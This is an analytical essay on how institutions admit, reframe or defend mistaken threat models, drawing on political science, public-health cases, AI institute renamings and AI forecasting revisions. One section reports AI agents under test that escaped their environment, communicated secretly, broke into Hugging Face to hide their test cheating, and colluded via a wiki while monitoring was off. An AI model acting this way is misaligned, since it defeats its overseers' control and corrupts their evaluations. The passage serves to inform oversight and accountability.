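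In their follow-up, Hood, Jennings and Copeland examined 106 responses by four heads of government facing personal scandals, among them Bill Clinton over Monica Lewinsky and Tony Blair over a donation from the head of Formula 1. The leaders tended to respond actively when blame was high, and to some extent they retreated in stages. Only personal statements had a systematic effect on the next day's blame. These findings give the hypothesis some support outside exam boards, but a president who lies about an affair knows the truth from the start. An institution with a mistaken threat model may discover its error gradually, which can look like a staged retreat.

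### Does the public punish an admission?

Leaders who refuse to admit an error because they expect voters to punish them for it may be misjudging the voters. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves (2022) ran survey experiments on a nationally representative American panel and on participants recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Participants considered a crisis, invented in some experiments and real in others. Miller and Reeves randomly assigned them to a version in which the executive accepted blame, one in which the executive blamed others, or a control version. They then asked whether participants approved of the executive, would vote for them and thought them a good leader.

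Executives who accepted blame kept more support than those who deflected it. Deflecting either made no difference or lowered people's opinion of the executive, and the pattern held after Miller and Reeves accounted for party loyalty and the severity of the crisis. They propose that accepting blame makes someone look like a stronger leader. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main result, because they could randomly assign what the executive said but not what participants thought of the executive's character.

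Admitting an error may still hurt a leader. Executives in the experiments were better off without a crisis, so a leader who might be able to hide the error faces a different choice from one the public already blames. Also, survey participants can't sue, cut a budget or withdraw a donation. An AI company's lawyers may advise against an apology that the public would welcome, and an advocacy group's director may worry more about a few large donors who paid for work on the threat than about the public.

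### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model shows how these costs could affect the choice between revising a threat model openly and reframing it. It is only an illustration, and its units are arbitrary. Reframing is cheaper when

R > F + qD

where R is the cost of revising now, F is the cost of reframing now, q is the chance that somebody later exposes the reframing, and D is the penalty if they do. With R = 10, F = 2 and D = 20, reframing pays as long as q is below 0.4. At a 20 percent chance of exposure, reframing has an expected cost of 6, against 10 for revision. At 60 percent it costs 14.

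R includes everything that an admission puts at risk, such as funding, legal liability and, for a regulator, a reputation for competence. If Miller and Reeves are right, leaders who worry about public opinion may be overestimating R. Better records and an evaluator working inside the company both raise q. The model applies to reframing that hides an error. D is small for an organization with good reasons for its new wording, because it has little to fear from someone comparing the new wording with the old.

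Leaders and their institutions can also face different values of q. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent a year, it is about 27 percent over three years and 41 percent over five. A director who expects to leave in three years faces an expected loss of about 7.4 from reframing, which is less than the loss from revising. The institution will still be there in year five, and over those five years its expected loss from reframing is 10.2, slightly more than from revising.

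Doubling the penalty D to 40 should deter some institutions from reframing, because reframing would then be worthwhile only if the chance of exposure were below 20 percent. But it can also discourage institutions that have already reframed from confessing. Suppose the leaders of one put the chance of exposure at 30 percent and value coming clean at 15, because they could then repair the programme openly. If critics punish a late confession as severely as an exposure, then with D at 20 confessing brings a net loss of 20 − 15 = 5, while silence brings an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6, so they confess. With D at 40, confessing brings a net loss of 25 and silence an expected loss of 12, so they keep quiet.

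A penalty that deters people from hiding an error can also deter those who have already hidden one from admitting it. A lighter penalty for those who come forward would help, if outsiders can tell a voluntary confession from one made because a newspaper was about to report the error.

### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published several accounts of the incident over the next five weeks, which provide a reasonable test of the staged-response hypothesis. In its threat model, OpenAI had evidently underestimated the danger from models still under test, since it ran these evaluations without safeguards that it used elsewhere.

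Flat denial would have been difficult for OpenAI. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on July 16, without knowing who was behind it, and had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI named itself on July 21 and later said it had learned on July 20 that its agents were responsible.

In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models had carried out the attack, listed repairs and promised a fuller investigation. It said it needed stronger protections and monitoring during tests, but didn't say anyone at the company had made a mistake. Much of the statement presented the breach as evidence of how capable AI models had become, and it invited security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins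 called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Under the exam study's codes, OpenAI began with a mixture of open inquiry and institutional remedy rather than denial, much as the Scottish ministers had.

Pressure for more detail grew quickly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on July 23, and the next day the company promised a technical report without giving a date, as Fortune (2026) reported. On July 25 Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had asked OpenAI to release the details and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. According to Fortune, when Hugging Face published a 23-page account, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own. In them, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also got into a few accounts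 on other services. It also described the limits of the problem, saying that it had found nothing else as serious and that the most capable model involved was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

The most damaging facts came out in August. On August 5, OpenAI researchers told a security conference that agents had been secretly communicating since May and had caused an outage inside the company on July 4, which alerted OpenAI to part of the problem. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI made repairs and continued training. On August 26, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". An internal team had noticed some of the agents' misconduct in late May, and OpenAI accepted that it should have acted sooner on early signals. It had not been running its monitoring system on these tests, and it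 estimated that the current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This was very different from the July 21 statement. OpenAI had paused some training, was still holding back its largest planned training run, and now required monitoring for a wide range of tests. It had named a failure and changed its practices, so its response on safeguards counts as a revision. The only step it didn't take was the last one in the exam study's table, since the post is signed "OpenAI" and no individual accepts fault in it.

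The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which OpenAI had requested in late July from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was graded, so that they could disguise cheating they had already done. In July OpenAI had written that the agents were trying to get the test's answers. In its August post, OpenAI agrees that most of the agents already had answers by the time they attacked, but doesn't mention that its earlier explanation was different. The omission is minor in this case because OpenAI had called its July findings preliminary, though it had also written that "all evidence" pointed to its explanation.

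The outside investigators could say little about who was to blame. They spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the way the company had handled its investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators, who took no payment, reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, listed other complaints, including that OpenAI had not given the investigators access to the model mainly responsible and had failed to preserve about 10 percent of the agents' logs. The admission about the warnings in late May therefore rests on OpenAI's word. Companies seldom invent evidence against themselves, which makes the admission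 more credible, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked whether it is complete.

The sequence fits the later part of the staged-response hypothesis fairly well, since OpenAI took 36 days to go from describing the breach to saying that it should have acted sooner. But OpenAI also learned a great deal in that time, and a company with nothing to hide might have released the same facts in the same order. The best evidence against this innocent explanation is that the first statement, on July 21, did not mention the warning signs one team had seen in May or the security incident another team had opened on July 5. OpenAI says the people leading the July 5 response did not know what the agents' communications meant. That is plausible in a large company, and the public record is too thin to show whether anyone held the information back.

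The cost model may also explain the order of events. Hugging Face was investigating the breach, so OpenAI's part in it was likely to come out anyway, and OpenAI disclosed it within about a day. Only insiders knew about the warnings in May, and those came out last. The model predicts this order when q is high for one fact and low for another, but the order doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI made the calculation.

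OpenAI's admission in August that its models were more dangerous than its safeguards had assumed was embarrassing, but it also showed customers and investors that the models were powerful. An institute that had spent five years warning about a threat that turned out to be minor would get no comparable benefit from admitting its error. OpenAI's candour is therefore weak evidence about how openly anyone would admit to having overstated a threat.

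As in England in 2002, more emerged after the fullest admission. Within two weeks, outside researchers revealed that other OpenAI agents had used an obscure German wiki in mid-June to help one another cheat on a task, and that OpenAI had found out (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). The August post had mentioned rare cases of unauthorized communication during training but not the wiki. This time outsiders could find the evidence themselves, yet OpenAI still had not disclosed it first. It then acknowledged the "wiki incident" and said it was working on a framework for when and how to share such incidents.

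## Why regulators admit some errors more readily than others

OpenAI admitted in August 2026 that it had understated a danger. Government agencies also find some errors easier to admit than others, and political scientists attribute the difference to what an agency is known for and who is watching it.

### The drug regulator's two errors

The leading account is *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Carpenter defines an agency's reputation as the beliefs that its various audiences hold about its particular abilities, roles and obligations. The FDA's audiences include Congress, drug companies, doctors, patients and the press. A good reputation is valuable because legislators give a trusted agency more power and companies are less inclined to fight it.

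Carpenter distinguishes four things an audience may care about in an agency: whether it gets results, whether it is honest and protects people, whether it has expertise, and whether it follows the rules. An agency can't always protect all four. If the FDA approves a drug quickly, patients may think the agency effective while scientists think it careless. An agency's response to criticism therefore depends on which part of its reputation is under attack and which audience is listening.

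The FDA owes much of its reputation to not having approved the sedative thalidomide. In 1960 a company applied to sell the drug in the United States, and an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. By the end of 1961 doctors elsewhere had linked it to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and Congress strengthened the agency's powers.

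When a regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims know what hurt them. Delaying a useful drug also kills people, but they die of their disease, and their families seldom learn that a drug could have saved them. In 1974 FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained that he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug. The agency can also approve a delayed drug later without embarrassment, but withdrawing an approved one suggests that it made a mistake.

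The harm from delay can become visible. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. These patients knew what they were waiting for and could say so on television. The agency did speed up access. Carpenter later found that the FDA generally reviewed drugs faster when the wealthiest patient group for the disease had more money and when the disease received more press coverage.

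### Why precautions are easier to add than to remove

The same reasoning explains why an agency may keep a precaution that it would no longer introduce. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution prevents one kind of disaster and brings the agency 10 units of complaints a year from the people it inconveniences. If the disaster happened, the agency would take 1,000 units of blame if it had never adopted the precaution, but 3,000 if it had dropped it, because critics could point to the decision and the person who signed it.

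An agency that wants only to minimize blame will add the precaution when the yearly chance of disaster is above 1 percent (10 ÷ 1,000), but will remove it only when the chance falls below 0.33 percent (10 ÷ 3,000). If experts first estimate the chance at 1.2 percent and better evidence then halves the estimate to 0.6 percent, the precaution stays. If the inconvenienced people then organize, as the AIDS activists did, and double their complaints to 20 units, the removal threshold rises to 0.67 percent (20 ÷ 3,000) and the agency drops the precaution without any new evidence about the danger.

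In this example, the gap between the two thresholds comes entirely from blame, because the disaster is equally bad whether or not the agency once had a precaution against it. Keeping a precaution after the evidence weakens can still be reasonable, since the evidence may weaken only temporarily and some disasters are irreversible.

### How Israel's banking regulator answered its critics

*Organizational Reputation, the Content of Public Allegations, and Regulatory Communication* (Gilad, Maor and Ben-Nun Bloom, 2015) tests whether an agency responds differently to accusations of lax regulation than to accusations of excessive regulation. It codes public criticism of Israel's banking regulator from 1996 to 2012 by the content of each allegation and the regulator's response. It then uses multinomial logistic regression to estimate how the chance of each possible response changes with the type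 of allegation.

The regulator tended to deny criticism that its regulation was excessive. It was more likely to acknowledge a problem when critics called its regulation too lenient, though it mostly blamed somebody else. This fits the earlier suggestion that AI institutes will find it harder to correct an overstated threat than an understated one, but an institute that admits it understated a threat may still blame someone else.

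The regulator could also stay silent. *Organizational Reputation, Regulatory Talk, and Strategic Silence* (Maor, Gilad and Ben-Nun Bloom, 2013), a companion study covering 1998 to mid-2009, found that it tended to do so on matters where its reputation was strong and on matters outside its jurisdiction. It answered criticism of its core work where its reputation was weaker or still forming. Silence can therefore be a sign of confidence, and an AI institute that ignores criticism of one of its threat models isn't necessarily hiding something.

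Both studies concern a single agency, and neither establishes who was right. Banks have a commercial interest in calling regulation excessive, so some of the regulator's denials may have been accurate.

Sometimes the audience that matters most to a regulator is its overseers rather than the public. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?* (2026) concerns offices of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, after a scandal. Because the commission's investigations were confidential, only the offices' superiors and the politicians overseeing the commission could have noticed if those offices investigated more companies afterwards. An agency can therefore try to repair its reputation with the people who control its budget without anyone else seeing a change.

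### Mad cow disease

Britain understated one threat and overstated another in its handling of mad cow disease. Government vets identified the disease, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), in November 1986. It destroys the brains of cattle, and it spread through feed made from the remains of infected animals. In February 1989 an expert working party concluded that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers stressed the reassurance more than the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

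On March 20, 1996, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that doctors had found ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that exposure to BSE was the most likely cause. Millions had eaten infected beef, but nobody knew how many would die, because scientists didn't know how much it took to infect someone or how long the disease took to appear. A 1997 paper in *Nature* gave a range of 75 to 80,000 cases, and another in 2000 put the upper limit at about 136,000. The British toll stands at 178 deaths. The 1997 forecast was not wrong, since that number falls within its range, but anyone who planned for 80,000 cases greatly overstated the threat, because the toll is only about 0.2 percent of that figure.

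An official admission of the first error came after Labour took power in the 1997 election and set up an inquiry under a senior judge, Lord Phillips. He reported in October 2000 that ministers had not lied but that their campaign of reassurance had been a mistake. Labour ministers could accept this with little political damage because their opponents had run most of the campaign.

The precautions took much longer to correct. In 1999 the FDA advised blood banks to turn away anyone who had spent six months or more in Britain between 1980 and 1996, and Australia introduced a similar ban in 2000. The bans were reasonable at the time, and in the following years doctors in Britain identified four people who had been infected with variant CJD through transfusions. All four had received blood before Britain finished introducing a filter for white blood cells in 1999, and doctors have found no such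 case among people who received filtered blood. Even so, both countries kept their bans until 2022. Australia's blood service expected lifting the ban to bring about 58,000 extra donations a year, and researchers estimated that it would cause less than one case of the disease per billion transfusions.

Some of this caution had a scientific reason. In 2013 researchers reported signs of infection in 16 of 32,441 stored appendixes, which suggests that about one in 2,000 people in Britain may be silent carriers. If the disease can take decades to appear, a few years without cases are weak evidence of safety. But Britain, where exposure was greatest, had to keep using its own residents' blood, so American and Australian regulators had a comparison group long before 2022. Fear of blame probably explains part of the remaining delay. Infecting a patient with a traveler's blood would have caused a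 scandal, whereas patients who went short of blood had no way of knowing that a former Londoner had been turned away.

### "Not airborne"

On March 28, 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) called it a "FACT" on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. The WHO's threat model was that the virus spread mainly through droplets that fall to the ground within a meter or two, and through contaminated hands and surfaces, so it advised people to wash their hands and keep their distance. This model understated the threat and was wrong about where it lay. If the virus also travels in fine particles that hang in the air, keeping a distance indoors isn't enough, and ventilation and better masks matter much more.

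Contrary evidence already existed from a choir rehearsal in Washington State on March 10, after which 53 of the 61 members who attended fell ill. In July 2020, 239 scientists backed an appeal for the WHO to recognize airborne spread, and within days the WHO conceded that it could not rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It issued detailed ventilation guidance in March 2021, but did not plainly use the word "airborne" on its main public page about how the virus spreads until December 2021, 21 months after the original announcement.

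In April 2024, after a long consultation with outside experts, the WHO proposed a new vocabulary that dropped the size boundary between droplets and aerosols and replaced both terms with "infectious respiratory particles" that travel "through the air". The WHO attributed much of the earlier confusion to the lack of agreed terms. That is partly fair, because hospital doctors and physicists had used "airborne" differently for decades. But ordinary readers in March 2020 understood what the organization was denying. The WHO had revised its advice, but its new terminology did not amount to admitting that the original statement was wrong. Its chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, had been more direct in November 2022, when she was about to leave. She told *Science* that the WHO should have acted much earlier and that the failure had harmed the organization.

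A regulator that always preferred caution would have warned of airborne spread at once, but the warning would have had visible drawbacks. Hospitals would have needed to give scarce respirators to far more staff. The warning would also have gone against the usage of infection control specialists, who reserved "airborne" for diseases such as measles and on whom the WHO depended for its technical reputation. Hardly anyone who caught the virus in a stuffy room, however, could trace their infection to the WHO's message. Together, the two cases suggest that agencies avoid whichever error will have identifiable victims or offend an important audience, and that this is often, but not always, the error of doing too little.

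The WHO's categorical denial of airborne spread in March 2020 also made the error harder to admit. If it had said that it had little evidence of airborne spread so far, it could have changed its advice later without contradicting itself.

### What an AI institute has to lose

Government AI institutes have less power than the FDA. Rost points out that Britain's AI Security Institute relies on companies for voluntary access to their models and can't block a release it considers unsafe. It therefore can't approve a dangerous product, but it can fail to notice that one is dangerous. If criminals then use the product in an attack, the institute's reputation for expertise will suffer.

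The opposite error, exaggerating a danger, hurts AI companies, which can object much more effectively than patients who needed a delayed drug. The companies know what a late release costs them, they have lobbyists, and the institutes need their cooperation. An AI institute may therefore face strong pressure from both directions, and the outcome depends on which audience the current government wants to please. The British and American governments both renamed their institutes in 2025, which suggests how political priorities can shape them.

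### From "Safety" to "Security" in Britain

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other government programmes were handling.

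As evidence, Kyle wrote that AI's capabilities in areas relevant to national security had clearly been rising for 18 months. That is a good reason to do more security work, but not to do less work on bias. He cited no finding that bias was less harmful than the government had thought.

The timing also points to politics. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had criticized excessive caution about AI, and Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's language closely resembled the American position. Rost also concludes that the change of scope was a political decision, not a technical one, though that is one analyst's judgment. Most likely, the evidence supported the new emphasis on security, while the name and the choice of what to leave out were political.

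Kyle denied that much had changed. He told Parliament that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on".

Fortune reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, likewise said its focus had been on security "from the start". Yet the government had launched the institute with a promise to explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure from that mandate. Ten months later, the institute's director also described a change, writing in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit" (Beaumont, 2025).

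This was a reframing of scope, judged by the four questions for telling revision from reframing. Some work changed, but ministers did not call the old remit wrong, and few people in 2023 would have thought that remit excluded bias. However, no threat model had clearly failed, so there may have been no error to admit.

The institute's work changed less than its name. It gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, and Kyle told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country. But the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* still includes autonomous systems, the resilience of society, and AI's influence on people, which go well beyond crime and espionage. By the end of 2025, the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to Beaumont, and had published a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants.

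Research on loss of control also continued. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that success rates on tests of whether models could copy themselves rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, although the institute had found no model trying to do so spontaneously. In February 2026 the institute announced 60 grants, from a fund that had reached £27 million, for research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. That October the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

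Critics had expected a bigger change. AI Now, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of AI. Kyle described the partnership as a way to assess scientific capabilities that people could use for good or harm. The institute's published agenda omits its work in this area, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of its effort has moved there.

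### Two new names in the United States

The American renaming was more openly political. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Unlike Kyle, Lutnick condemned the old approach, but he criticized the previous administration's motives and presented no evidence that it had overestimated any particular danger. As with Labour and mad cow disease, criticizing past policy was easy because someone else was responsible for it.

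Lutnick's list of tasks kept much of the old work. The center would make voluntary testing agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome regulation abroad. The word "demonstrable" matters most for threat models because it favors dangers that tests can already show over dangers like loss of control, where evidence may arrive late. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie still thought the center was continuing the institute's core mission, and for the first year this was largely right. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the center was still testing models in May 2026 and had expanded its work with companies, although observers had expected it to switch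 from safety to accelerating AI.

The larger change came in June 2026, when officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order had the National Security Agency decide which models were advanced enough for voluntary review before release (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Later that month Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the center publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

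The center had still not resumed publication in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had no permanent head, and its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The center had also been renamed a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Trump had announced in September that he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026), so the center's new name followed his vocabulary, and outsiders can't infer anything from it about the center's test results.

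Secrecy could make some corrections easier, since staff can tell the White House that an earlier warning was overstated without embarrassing themselves in public. But it also makes the White House the center's main audience, and the White House has its own reasons to prefer some findings to others. Outside scientists will have little chance to notice if the center gets a threat model wrong, and the companies and foreign institutes that relied on its earlier work may never hear of the correction.

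## How forecasters and campaigners defend or change failed predictions

An agency can correct some errors without anyone but its overseers noticing, but forecasters and campaigners can seldom correct theirs privately, because they make their predictions in public and their influence depends on people believing them. They can, however, argue that a prediction hasn't really failed, which a minister with thousands of missing exam results cannot do.

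### What Tetlock's experts did when they were wrong

The best evidence on how experts handle failed predictions comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, nearly all with postgraduate training. By 2003 they had made 82,361 forecasts. They typically judged how likely a country was to have more, less or about the same amount of something, such as economic growth or political freedom. The experts did little better than if they had given all three outcomes the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules.

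On some questions Tetlock also checked who changed their minds. Before the outcome was known, each expert said how confident they were in their own account of what was driving events, how likely an outcome was if that account was right, and how likely it was if the main rival account was right. Bayes' rule then determines how much the expert's confidence should change. Suppose an expert is 80 percent confident in her own account, and gives a coup a 20 percent chance if it is right and a 60 percent chance if the rival account is right. If the coup happens, her confidence should fall to 57 percent.

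When events surprised them, the experts changed their views less than their own earlier answers implied they should. Tetlock called those who explained most things with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". The foxes made about 59 percent of the implied change and the hedgehogs about 19 percent. In the coup example, a fox would end up at about 67 percent and a hedgehog at about 76 percent. In two regions, the hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

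Tetlock called the arguments experts used to defend their failed predictions belief-system defences. Some experts said they were wrong only about timing, so a country they had expected to break up by a certain year would still break up later. Others said the predicted event almost happened. Those who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power could point to the hardliners' coup of August 1991, and those who had expected Canada to split could point to the 1995 referendum, which Quebec's separatists lost by about one percentage point. Some said the conditions for the prediction were never met, for instance because a government had only half carried out the reforms that were supposed to make its country rich. Others argued that their mistake was prudent because it was better to overestimate Soviet aggression than to underestimate it.

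Any of these excuses may be true, and the referendum really was close. But they are suspicious because people use them so selectively. Experts whose predictions had come true hardly ever said that they had almost been wrong, although a close result counts against the winner's theory as much as it supports the loser's. When Tetlock gave experts partial credit for their excuses, the gap between foxes' and hedgehogs' scores shrank but didn't readily disappear. He also found that open-mindedness can go too far. Foxes who imagined many scenarios gave them probabilities that added up to well over 100 percent.

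Tetlock kept his participants anonymous, so they had no public reputation to protect when they explained themselves to him. Fear of blame can't be the whole reason people defend failed predictions, then. Some find their own excuses convincing, and an AI institution would still face that problem if it removed every penalty for error. According to a summary of Tetlock's book by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, journalists prefer decisive hedgehogs to foxes who hedge, so the public may hear most from the people least likely to change their minds.

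### The flood that never came

For most of the past 70 years, people have cited a small group near Chicago as evidence that believers cling to failed predictions. Dorothy Martin, who believed that she received messages from extraterrestrials, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her followers gathered at her house and went outside several times expecting to be picked up. Early on the 21st, Martin announced that, according to a new message, the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off.

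The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter had infiltrated the group with paid observers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that members who had previously avoided publicity now began seeking converts. They attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who had given up a great deal for the prophecy could reduce the discomfort by persuading others it was true.

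Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used newly unsealed archives to argue that nearly all of this is false. The group had been seeking converts before the deadline. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, had issued two press releases about the flood and lost his university job after trying to convert student patients. After the deadline, Martin recanted, the group dissolved and the recruiting stopped. Kelly also says the researchers interfered heavily. They fabricated psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted he had "precipitated" the climactic events.

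Other researchers had already struggled to repeat the finding. Kelly cites a group of Pentecostals who did not start recruiting after the apocalypse they predicted did not happen, a Baha'i group that shrank and lost conviction, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses that found that failed predictions hurt recruitment. Reviews that found the opposite tended to look back at groups that still existed, which leaves out those that collapsed. One influential review cited five groups as having survived, but Kelly found that two had disintegrated immediately, one had lost most of its strength, and the fate of another could not be verified.

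Kelly's strongest evidence concerns one group, and a commenter in an online discussion, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, suspected him of overselling the difference between the book and the archive, but admitted to having read neither. Even if Kelly is right, some movements survive failed prophecies. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on October 22, 1844. When he did not, most of them left, but a remnant decided that the date had marked an event in heaven, and the Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of this group. The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on Martin's group, although a 2024 replication across 39 laboratories failed to find one of the theory's standard laboratory effects.

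Martin's followers are therefore poor evidence that AI campaigners or AI sceptics will grow louder after a failed prediction. Quiet departure seems at least as common, and it is easy to miss because a safety group that closes, or a commentator who changes subject, publishes no defence to study. Professionals may also defend a failed prediction for longer than believers do. If Kelly is right, the psychologists protected a failed prediction in 1954, when they had careers and a theory to build on it.

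### The AI Futures Project moves its date both ways

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They have since moved their forecasts later and then earlier, and have published most of the numbers.

| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI rapidly accelerates its own development | 2027 the likeliest single year; Daniel Kokotajlo's median 2028 |
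| End of 2025 | AI codes better than a leading company's best engineers | Kokotajlo's median 2029; Eli Lifland's about 2032 |
| April 2026 | A company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028, down from late 2029 |
| August 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Kokotajlo gives even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | All the update's authors think 2027 likely |

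(A median here is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The milestones differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.)

Kokotajlo attributed the 2025 delay to better models and slightly slower progress than expected, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the original timelines. Critics read the change as a collapse. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and reported that White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry about having been misled.

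The project replied in January 2026, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that several newspapers had made the delay look longer than it was by comparing its old most likely year with its new medians. The record supports this explanation. On the day the scenario was published, Alexander (2025) wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. But the project was less careful about what most readers would see. It named the scenario after the earlier year, did not add a note about medians to the scenario's front page until November 2025, and admitted that it had not reported them very prominently.

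Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to 75 percent. The scenario's events take about 32 months, from April 2025 to December 2027. At 65 percent of the pace, they would take 49 months and end in about May 2029. Estimating the pace is a much better way to defend a prediction as "too early" than simply repeating the claim, because anyone can check the estimate. Progress at 20 percent of the pace would have suggested that the scenario itself was wrong.

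In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecast dates slightly earlier and said their main method had "huge weaknesses". It relied on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knew what length would correspond to full automation. They added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

Less than three months later, the model erred in the opposite direction from the one its critics expected, by underestimating how much AI would speed up progress. METR, the evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive,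 had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November 2026.

We can use that figure to measure the failure. Suppose someone had put even odds on Kokotajlo's version and on a rival that gave the speed-up a 30 percent chance. If METR's estimate is right, their belief in Kokotajlo's version should fall to about 12 percent. But METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end of that range there would be much less to explain.

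This is mostly revision, judged by the four questions for telling revision from reframing. The forecasters stated their old numbers and discussed "why the AI Futures Model was wrong". They kept the scenario's core claim that automating AI research would lead quickly to superintelligence. Their advice changed more in urgency than in kind. They now call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development, but in the summer they had already published a plan for slowing it.

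The speed of the change also calls for some caution about the new forecast. One of its methods keeps the old model and discards every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimate. If fewer than 4 percent of the futures match, the result comes from the few in which the model produced the right speed-up, perhaps for the wrong reasons. This method gives February 2027 as the date for AI that can replace the best researchers. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the filtered model alone. However, several of these extrapolations use the same few months of data from one company.

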